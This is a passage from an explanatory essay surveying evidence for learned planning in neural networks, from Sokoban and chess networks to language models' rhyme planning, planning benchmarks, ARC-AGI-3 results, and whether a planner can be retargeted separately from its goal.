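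A filter that continues a "push right" arrow into the next square on the right contains a small piece of a world model, because a box pushed right ends up there. The whole board updates at once, so several paths can grow at the same time and meet in the middle. Breadth-first search spreads across a maze in a similar way, but from one end.

The plan also responds to changes in the level. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the level had started, the network found another way in all five examples. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it switched in three examples out of five. They suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones. It even formed routes from boxes to targets in levels with no player on the board, although it sometimes erased them later.

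### Half a test passed

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a DRC on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. They trained probes for several parts of a plan, edited the network's activity to change each part, and measured how often its behaviour changed to match.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that had the intended effect |
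|---|---|---|
| The direction of a box's next push from a square | 0.86 | 49% |
| The direction the player takes from a square | 0.72 | 7% |
| The next box | 0.74 | 6% |
| The next target | 0.54 | 5% |

The last three rows show that a probe alone can be misleading. The network contains fairly good information about which box comes next, but editing that information hardly affects its play. The box arrows matter much more. The probe for them predicted pushes 50 moves ahead with at least 90% accuracy, and edits made with it often failed because they would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%. This test is more lenient because it gives each edit three chances.

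Bush and colleagues were far more successful at changing the player's path, probably because their levels offered two similar routes and they kept the shorter one closed throughout. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually returned to a better one. This makes single edits look weak, but one would expect it from a system that keeps replanning.

They also explained why extra time helps. Six extra steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. On levels the network solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early. The network also gained time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though it lost points for every move. It did this mostly at the start of a level and when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster during these circles than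 at other times. Giving the network six extra steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

The two groups disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think its behavior strongly resembles a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues count a process as search only if it generates several plans, predicts how each would turn out and chooses the best. They found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan or holds alternative plans at the same time. The levels on which the network needed more thinking time were also not the ones on which A* had to explore more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

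This disagreement matters less for Ruthenis's claim than it seems to. Wentworth's definition of search does not require comparing complete plans, and proposing a path and then pruning it at a wall, as the network does, seems to count as search even under Sourbut's stricter definition.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search, as KataGo does for Go. With the search switched off, the network picks a move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network looks ahead during that pass. They used tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

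Suppose White can sacrifice the queen on h7, the black king has to take it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. Before the sacrifice, h4 may be an ordinary empty square. Disturbing the network's internal activity for h4 should make it less likely to play the sacrifice if it has found the checkmate, but should matter little if it chooses the sacrifice without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues found that disturbing the activity for the squares of future moves did have an unusually large effect. Cutting one connection that carried information between the relevant squares also sharply reduced the network's preference for the correct move.

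The puzzles favoured look-ahead, so the results do not show how often the network relies on it in ordinary positions. The study also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for different distances. He also found evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

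Look-ahead also does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the right move partway through its layers and then drop it. The paper attributes these failures to learned priors (general preferences about moves) that override the look-ahead. This fits Ruthenis's expectation that reflexes will at first override a planner developing alongside them, but it does not show whether more training would change this.

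Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban network about where planners come from. Leela's networks learn from games that the program plays against itself using tree search, so their training already includes a planner for them to imitate. The Sokoban network learned from its own moves and rewards, with no search in its training.

### Chess without search

A network can play chess very well in a single pass. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a newer Leela network with only 15 layers, won all five games without using search against a player rated above 2100. Five games against one strong amateur are a small test, but other researchers have measured play without search on a much larger scale.

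*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the value that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, gives each legal move in a position. The training data contained about 15 billion of Stockfish's estimates, covering positions from ten million online games. The transformer played by choosing the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and played well in positions it had never seen.

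The transformer can avoid search during a game because a planner, Stockfish, had already searched ahead to produce its training values. Stockfish took about a twentieth of a second for each value, which would have added up to 24 years on a single processor. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) accordingly describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. The transformer is therefore not a clear counterexample to the claim that demanding problems require planning.

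The copy is good but imperfect, as *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) points out. *Stop Regressing* (2024) kept the same setup but improved the copy by changing how the network represented Stockfish's values during training. On 10,000 puzzles, this closed the gap with a version of AlphaZero that ran 400 search simulations before each move. Full programs with search are still extremely strong. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, although these come from games between computers and are not comparable with the transformer's Lichess rating.

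"Without search" also describes only the program around the network. We can't tell from playing strength whether the transformer looks ahead internally, as Leela's network does, or relies on a vast number of subtle heuristics. Either way, the transformer is good evidence that a system can do without an explicit planner at run time when the rules stay fixed and something else can plan in advance. We can't infer much from it about systems that have to deal with attacks nobody has already searched through.

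### One game and one objective

Sokoban suits planning well because its rules are compact, its levels vary and mistakes can make a level unsolvable. Training on rewards alone produced a system that forms plans, revises them and acts on them. This result supports the fourth step of Ruthenis's argument more directly than the experiments in which small transformers struggled to search large maps.

The DRC's map-shaped memory helped it, though, as did a game in which each square mostly affects its neighbours. Bush and colleagues also found plans in a ResNet, so recurrence isn't necessary, but the ResNet also processes the board square by square. They say it remains an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. In a simplified Pac-Man, they found little sign of a plan for the whole game. They had more success with probes for the next 16 steps, but call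 these results very preliminary.

The learned method generalizes only partly to levels larger than those used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the DRC's output stage, which accepts only one board size, with probes that work on any size. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded on every board up to 15 by 15 and failed on all larger ones, however much computation time it was given.

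The DRC can pursue different goals in a limited sense. The board shows where the targets are, and if someone moves them, the network plans new routes. But the board can only specify goals of the form "put the boxes on these targets", not goals such as keeping a corridor clear or gathering the boxes in a corner. A chess network's goal is even more fixed, because checkmate is not an input. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on Stockfish's choices can combine familiar elements in unfamiliar situations. This generality is useful, but it does not give the network a new objective.

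A change in the rules would probably be harder for the DRC than a change in the layout. The network reads the walls from the board, so it can plan around a new one immediately. But if the account of its filters is right, the weights that produce the arrows also encode how boxes move. If the player could pull boxes as well as push them, the network would have nowhere to record the new rule and would need further training before it could use pulls in its plans.

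## Testing language models for general planning

The Sokoban network could plan only for goals of one form. A language model can return a plan for any goal that a user can put into words, so it already seems to fit Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search. But its training text contains an enormous number of human-written plans, and recombining those could look very much like working out new ones. In 2023, Ruthenis made a prediction about this that can be tested on later models.

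### A prediction from 2023

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argued that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, much as a programming language either can or cannot express every computation. General intelligence here means an algorithm that is very close to the general planner of the 2022 claim and can also produce new heuristics in unfamiliar environments.

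Ruthenis believed that language models lacked general-purpose planning. If a prompt sets a made-up variable, vulpnftj, to −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, a model answers 2, although the name almost certainly never appeared in its training data. Ruthenis's explanation was that training has built an arithmetic module with blank slots, and the model puts the name in one slot and the value in another. More abstract modules, such as one for solving equations of any kind, have slots for simpler modules. On this view, a model adapts to a prompt by filling slots, but only training can build a new module, so scaling up such models would not produce general intelligence.

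Ruthenis admitted to being uneasy about this argument and to rechecking it after seeing some of the models' outputs. Ruthenis also conceded that enough modules would amount to full general intelligence "in the limit", though getting there this way could be extremely inefficient.

The prediction is hard to test by observing a model's behavior. If a model masters a new board game, the game may be similar enough to familiar ones that combining known strategies is sufficient. Inventing a new field of science would settle the question, but Ruthenis expected that only a dangerously superhuman system could do that. A general planner could also go unnoticed while it had few resources and heuristics still overrode it.

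Part of the evidence in 2023 was that the models' ideas seemed stale and included no scientific breakthroughs. That evidence has weakened. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, though this is still a much smaller achievement than founding a new field.

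A commenter asked Ruthenis what one should expect to see if there were no threshold, or one so low that the simple networks of the 1990s had already crossed it. Computing offers a precedent, since extremely simple machines can perform any computation. The commenter added that logic, strategic games and language had each seemed to require a general core until engineers found ways to do without one. Ruthenis replied that without a threshold, animals' mental abilities should vary more than they do, and humans should generalise less well.

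A language model can plan within the single pass that produces each token (a word or part of a word), or in text it writes before answering. Researchers must test these separately, since a model may be poor at one and good at the other.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for planning within a forward pass by studying how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have started looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

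To find out, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using *features*, most of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced which features had led to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" as the model wrote 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model does not always plan, or their method missed some plans.

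Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they measured how a model's average internal activity differed between first lines with each ending. They then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. Before this change, one model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After it, the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

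Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words in the middle of a line lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, then had the model supply the final word again. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made it more likely. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with a billion parameters.

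In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a stricter test and found much less planning. They steered models from the Qwen-3 family towards a new rhyme and collected the resulting lines. If those lines led up to the new rhyme, a steered model should complete them with that rhyme more often than it does the original lines. It used the new rhyme about equally often for both. Even the largest model they studied, with 14 billion parameters, usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, it retrieved the sound it had to match.

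Planning was clearer over shorter distances. A model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and features for the upcoming noun were active before it chose the article. Switching off such features made errors more common in these cases, and amplifying them where a model had failed greatly improved its answers.

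The models that could do this with grammar did not do it with verse. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with tasks that are common and matter for the training score, rather than acquiring one mechanism for all tasks. For single passes in models of this size, their conclusion is close to what Ruthenis described.

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why ordinary training gives a model so little reason to plan. The model learns to predict the next word of a finished text. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant". A model that trains on its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning helps it more.

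A model can also contain information about a rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme fairly well. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme, although this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did.

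Those two models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A model that looks back at "fright" whenever it needs the sound doesn't have to choose "night" in advance. But in Gemma, five small components carried most of the rhyme information to the line break, and later passes used it from there.

### How many steps fit into one pass

Planning a rhyme requires the model to choose only one future word. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps of a route a model can work out in a single pass. On each map, several branches of equal length lead from a starting place. Suppose one branch runs from the start through *a* and *b* to *c*, and another through *d* and *e* to *f*. If the target is *f*, the right first move is *d*. The model can find this move by working backwards from *f*, but nothing about *d* itself distinguishes it from *a*.

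Xu and colleagues trained each model on maps of a single length and scored only its first move. A tiny transformer beat chance on problems that needed up to three steps of look-ahead. The far larger GPT-4o reached five steps. They could not train GPT-5.4, but it reached seven steps after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt.

The models had more trouble finding the method than applying it. Models trained directly on routes of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but models trained on five steps could then do better than chance on eight. A model that traces a six-step route back only two steps still has to guess the first move, so its partial progress doesn't improve its score. This is an exact example of the worry that a partly developed planner brings no benefit. Training on a mix of short and long routes, as Saparov and colleagues did, avoids the problem because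 the short routes reward the first steps of the method.

Training models to write out the backward steps also avoids it. Models that Xu and colleagues trained this way solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

### Search in written reasoning

Developers use reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models* to make use of writing. The model writes out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, checking becomes more common, so nobody has to show the model when to check a step or go back to an earlier one. The model also has to continue from its own errors during this training, the pressure that Hanna and Ameisen found missing from ordinary training.

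*From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes how they form new hypotheses and pursue alternative solutions, often writing more than 2,000 tokens on a hard problem. Some models also work out several solutions in a row on easy arithmetic, where there is nothing to gain from doing so.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) argues that reasoning models wander through possible solutions instead of searching them systematically. The models in the study took invalid steps, explored the same possibilities repeatedly and drew conclusions that did not follow from their reasoning. They could seem competent on simple tasks, but their performance fell sharply on complex ones.

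Occasional errors are enough to cause such a fall. If each step has a 5% chance of an uncorrected error, a ten-step solution is correct 60% of the time and a fifty-step solution only 8% of the time. A* keeps an exact list of the cells it has explored, whereas a reasoning model has to recover that information from its own text.

A model's written reasoning does not seem to copy a plan that already exists inside the network. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity could be used to predict the coming tokens of its reasoning. For the next two tokens, the right one was among the top five guesses more than half the time. Prediction worked much further ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. However, this test could miss a plan, because a model could settle on an approach before settling on the exact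 words.

### Planning problems in disguise

Formal planning problems provide a stricter test of written reasoning, because a program can check every step of the answer. Researchers can also disguise a familiar problem by replacing words like "stack", along with the name of every object and condition, with random strings. The problem is logically the same, so a classical planner can still solve it, but a model that relies on remembered solutions may fail.

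Early language models failed badly on tests of general planning. In *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, GPT-4 solved 4.3% of block-stacking problems disguised with misleading names and 2% of those disguised with random names. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model trained on planning problems, but never on disguised ones, produced no valid plans for disguised block-stacking. It tended to use the actions of the original problem instead.

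In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report a large improvement in language models' planning. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest block-stacking problems had 477 blocks. The models could reason at length but could not use other software, and a separate program checked their plans. The classical planners, which included LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, had 30 minutes per problem.

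| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the models' plans were long. GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps, which would be almost impossible with the error rate in the earlier example. So either errors at each step have become extremely rare on some problems, or the models now catch most of them.

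Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Sokoban and block-stacking, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved 141 problems under ordinary names and 134 in disguise. In the four it did recognise, its total fell from 104 to 97. The loss was seven problems in each group, so recognition does not explain why the model did so well in disguise.

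A high score can also come from a good heuristic. In block-stacking, the model often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This method always works, never takes more than two moves per block, and involves no search. It is sensible when any valid plan will do, but success with it gives no evidence that the model could plan where no such rule exists.

The results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, a domain with repetitive action patterns, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. Gemini also failed on nine problems in an elevator domain where every classical planner solved all 45. Classical planners fail on some domains too, so this unevenness does not rule out a general planner, but it makes a total score a poor predictor of how a model will perform on a new domain.

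The models also needed far more computation. A classical planner typically solves these problems in seconds on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. A language model uses this memory for much more than planning, but its success is not evidence that memory limits favoured a compact planner.

### Games without instructions

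Every problem in those tests came with a complete statement of the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026), a set of turn-based puzzle games, provides neither. The player sees a screen and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying actions. The games avoid language and knowledge of the outside world. Humans can solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

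*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported similar results for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for a single model.

The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the games. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to fit its input. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several reasoning levels.

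| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the better memory, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Much of Astra's difficulty in the Standard harness was therefore probably keeping track of what it had learned about a game. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July 2026, when preserving reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. Critics quoted by Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that rival developers cannot use the software behind Astra's higher score. That is a good reason to compare models on the Standard harness, but it matters less for judging whether Astra can plan,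 since any planner needs to remember its observations.

Astra also learned from little experience. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, whereas blind trial and error would normally take many more.

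Astra's notes provide more direct evidence. It used its own compact notation to record the objects, their positions and the rules it had inferred. One note in a game with adjustable mechanisms lists three steps: extend one mechanism, retract another, then shorten the first. A rule that always moved each part towards its final position would not normally extend a mechanism and then shorten it two steps later.

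In another test, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. Human players had no such tools, so the test was not a fair comparison with them, but it produced a world model and a search method written as code that anyone can read.

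Other developers have built this division of labour into their systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, in which a language model can have another component build a runnable model of the game, test it against the evidence and plan with it. Tycho scored 100% on the public games. Outside developers submit the leaderboard's results, and ARC Prize leaves checking them to the community.

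### What success on new problems reveals

Astra's results are hard to explain by a store of complete plans, because the games that determined its score are not public and each has its own rules. Ruthenis's modules could explain them more easily. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and many of their parts, such as mazes and moving guards, are familiar from other games. A model with slots for obstacles, controls and targets could fill them in as it explored. ARC Prize warns that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

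Ruthenis's account has more difficulty explaining the programs. Astra built a new module, without any change to its weights, when it wrote and used a predictor for patrols in an unfamiliar game. Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what counts as the system. If the system includes the files Astra writes, it can build new modules, some of which search a world model. If the system is only the network, it could be just filling slots when it writes such a program, since its training data contains many maze solvers.

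These models also do not test the prediction that scaling alone would fail. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to training for problems that require reasoning. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 also depended heavily on memory. Ruthenis had remarked that language models were not trained to pursue goals on their own, and that training them to do so properly might need an advance as large as the transformer. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning may be part of that advance, in which case the recent results are consistent with the prediction about scaling but undermine the pessimism about language models that accompanied it.

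A gradual change can produce improvement this fast, so the speed does not by itself show that the ability is all-or-nothing. Suppose a level requires 20 correct inferences in a row. A model that gets each one right 80% of the time finishes the level about 1% of the time. At 98% per inference, it finishes 67% of the time. ARC Prize did observe something like a threshold within individual games, where models generally played about as efficiently as humans once they understood the rules. That threshold concerns knowledge of one game, and a model can pass it in some games but not in others.

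Success also doesn't show how the network uses the world model in its notes. Astra might calculate its moves from the rules it has written down, or it might choose them in some other way and write the rules alongside. Researchers could test this by changing one rule in the notes, such as the direction in which a control turns. If Astra relies on the notes to plan, it should then change every part of its plan that uses that control. ARC Prize read the notes for its analysis but did not edit them.

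## Is the planner separate from the goal?

The fifth step of the argument is that the besieged thermostat's planner would work for any goal, such as keeping the cellar dry. That would require a search procedure that accepts the new goal, search heuristics that are useful for cellars, and a world model that includes water. The thermostat could meet the first requirement and still be useless at keeping the cellar dry.

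### Reasons to expect separation

One reason to think the planner is separate from the goal is the recursion described earlier, in which a planner that takes a goal as input calls itself on subproblems. Wentworth adds that such a planner takes a much shorter program than building in each objective. The argument covers only goals that come up as subgoals. For example, the thermostat already has to plan for a dry cellar if its fuel is stored there. But if nothing in the cellar ever affects the room, the thermostat may have no way even to describe that goal.

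Wentworth also explains why heuristics should depend on the environment more than on the goal. An environment has stable constraints, such as the laws of physics, how fast people can travel and how much money they have. The same few constraints tend to be the tightest for many different goals. The busy shopper who first looked for a gap in the calendar should also start there when planning a workout or a trip to the cinema. He adds that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, while other details get lost in noise. In the thermostat example, heating, cooking and pumping water all depend on the total amount of coal but not on the position of each lump.

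Ruthenis gives a further reason in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*: problems that look separate can affect each other. An AI playing chess against someone while arguing with them could win the game by making the argument more distracting. A planner that knew only chess could not find that plan. Since nobody can say in advance which facts will matter for a goal, Ruthenis expects a central planner with access to the whole world model.

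Ruthenis conceded that the evidence for a unified world model was mixed. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as if it stood there, but did not mention the tower when the subject was Rome. Ruthenis suspected that researchers had not yet recognised the unified model, and that such a model might become useful only in more capable systems.

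### A structural test and a use for it

Wentworth counts a planner as separate if the goal it receives and the plan it produces form a *Markov blanket* around it. Once an observer knows both, the state of the rest of the system gives no further information about what happened inside the planner. The planner's queries to the world model are an exception, and he leaves their form open. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* adds a separate representation of the agent's values, which selects among the outcomes the planner predicts.

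A planner can respond to its goal input and still fail this test. Suppose the thermostat's planner drops every plan that would cool the room, whatever goal it receives. It may do well at keeping the cellar dry, but it will never produce a plan to open the doors on a dry, frosty day. The old goal still affects the plans without going through the input. A planner can also be separate from its goal but very narrow, like one that accepts only temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees as goals.

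In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed a use for a planner that is separate from its goal. He assumed that an AI would contain a retargetable search process and that its internal concepts would roughly match human ones. Researchers with good enough interpretability tools would find the AI's concept of what they want it to pursue, such as its user's intentions. They would then find the search process and write that concept into its goal input. The process also calls itself on subproblems, so they would replace only the outermost goal.

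This would remove the *inner alignment* problem, the risk that training gives an AI a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The developers would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth would not want to rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He also expected researchers would have to redo the edit throughout training, while the search process was only partly formed.

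### Heuristics that fit only one goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that the systems people worry about would contain this kind of search. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million plans, but then most of the work is generating those candidates, and a new goal does not change how the model generates them. Shah also asked why training would not fill a system that only ever has one goal with heuristics specific to that goal.

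Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search would still run if its goal were changed from winning to maximising its number of pawns. But its rules for judging positions estimate the chance of winning, so they would no longer help, and neither would its tables of solved endgames.

The maze from the earlier A* example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the system has always had X as its goal and so stores the true walking distance from every cell to X. It can use these distances as *h* instead of the grid distance, which ignores walls. The table gives the number of cells A* takes off its list under each kind of guidance.

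| Guidance | Cells taken to reach X | Cells taken to reach Y |
|---|---|---|
| None (*h* is always zero) | 16 | 11 |
| Grid distance to the current goal | 10 | 7 |
| Stored walking distances to X | 8 | 14 |

When the goal is X, the stored distances keep the search on the shortest route, so they are the best guide to X. If someone changes the goal to Y but leaves the stored distances in place, the search first goes all the way to X and does worse than it would with no guidance. This happens even though the goal input works perfectly in every row, so retargeting the system means replacing its heuristics as well as its goal.

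Wentworth's answer was relaxation, which produces new heuristics for each new goal, as the grid distance does here. The loss of efficiency is small in this maze, ten cells instead of eight. The commenter who raised Stockfish expected a far larger loss in practice, because good specialised heuristics multiply a program's speed. A respondent replied that an AI good enough at generalising to be dangerous could not be so specialised. The commenter pointed out that humans are general too, yet find some goals much harder than others. An AI with a new goal might pursue it competently and still lose to AIs that had trained for their own goals.

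Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether someone who could edit an adult's brain could easily retarget that adult. Shah expected that they couldn't. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people take on fairly arbitrary tasks at their jobs, although the result would be far more single-minded than a normal human. He accepted that most people spend most of their time acting on stored solutions instead of searching. By the end, Shah found Wentworth's architecture plausible, but he still expected real systems to rely mainly on heuristics for the tasks they had trained on.

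### A planner without a stored world model

Alex Flint's program without tidy modules, mentioned earlier, removes the boundary between planning and modelling. For each candidate world model, it adjusts a single plan slightly in the direction that is better according to that model, with the size of the adjustment proportional to the model's score.

For example, suppose a system must plan how much heat to add overnight to keep a room at 20 degrees, and the room will lose 2, 4 or 6 degrees. Given the evidence, the probabilities of these losses are 10%, 30% and 60%, so the average loss is 5 degrees. A conventional system would store the three probabilities and calculate that adding 5 degrees of heat minimizes the expected squared error.

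Flint's program might start with no heat. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every batch contains all three candidates, and each one pulls the setting towards its own figure by half the remaining distance times its probability. In the first round the candidates add 0.1, 0.6 and 1.8 degrees, which brings the setting to 2.5. The next rounds give 3.75 and 4.375, and after ten rounds the setting is 4.995. The program throws the scores away after each round, so it never stores an estimate of the heat loss. (With random batches the setting would also jump about, and the program would have to take smaller and smaller steps to settle.)

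Flint conceded that his program needs extra computation. Here it needs ten times as much, because it scores 30 candidates and the conventional system scores three. The gap widens when goals change, because Flint's program has to start again for each one. With a hundred target temperatures and the same evidence, it scores 3,000 candidates, while the conventional system still needs only its original three scores. Storing three scores would avoid the repetition, but those stored scores would be a world model. A system that uses the same beliefs for many decisions therefore needs the separation to be efficient.

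A shortage of memory can instead favour the mixed design, because Flint's program needs room for only one batch of candidate models at a time, even if there are billions. That design might be better for a single decision with plenty of time and little memory. Flint's robot factory example favours separation, though, since he presented its predictor and policy search as ways to speed up a process that already worked without them.

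The program does keep its goal separate. The target of 20 degrees appears only in the formula for the error, and changing it to 18 brings the setting to 3 degrees of heat. A system could therefore fail Wentworth's test for a distinct world model and still have a planner that accepts new goals.

### World models that serve one goal

A world model can also be tied to a goal because of what it leaves out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a system with limited capacity should not try to predict everything. It should predict whatever affects its estimates of *value*, the total reward it can expect from each state. Systems commonly calculate these values with *Bellman updates*. Given a policy and a provisional value *v* for every state, an update sets the value of a state to the average of

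*r* + *γv*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them.

Suppose that running the thermostat's old boiler can have these results.

| Result | True probability | Simplified model |
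|---|---|---|
| Warm room, dry cellar | 50% | 80% |
| Warm room, flooded cellar | 30% | 0% |
| Cold room, dry cellar | 20% | 20% |

If only the room's temperature affects the value, the simplified model works as well as the true one, because both give an 80% chance of a warm room. But the simplified model gives a 100% chance of a dry cellar, when the true chance is 70%. A planner that used it for the goal "keep the cellar dry" would run the boiler as if doing so carried no risk.

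Grimm and colleagues prove that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. The earlier world with 25 states and four actions had 2,400 independent transition probabilities. Given four policies that differ enough to reveal the effect of every action, 13 independent value functions leave at most 1,200 degrees of freedom, and 25 leave none. This fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues that competence at many multi-step goals requires a predictive model. A system with one goal has much less need to be accurate about everything else, although its subgoals will require some breadth.

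Grimm and colleagues show that when a model is too small to be exact, training it to predict every transition as well as possible can give worse values than training the same model differently. The memory shortage that favours a single shared planner can therefore also favour a world model that fits only one goal.

In Ruthenis's example, an AI that learns to drive a car has no reason to keep information about planes overhead, although it should notice heavy clouds because they bring rain. Ruthenis suggests that if researchers could read an AI's world model, they might discard the rest of the AI and write a new planner to use with the model. But a new planner using the driving AI's world model would be no help with goals that involve planes, because the model leaves planes out.

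### How well MuZero's model supports planning

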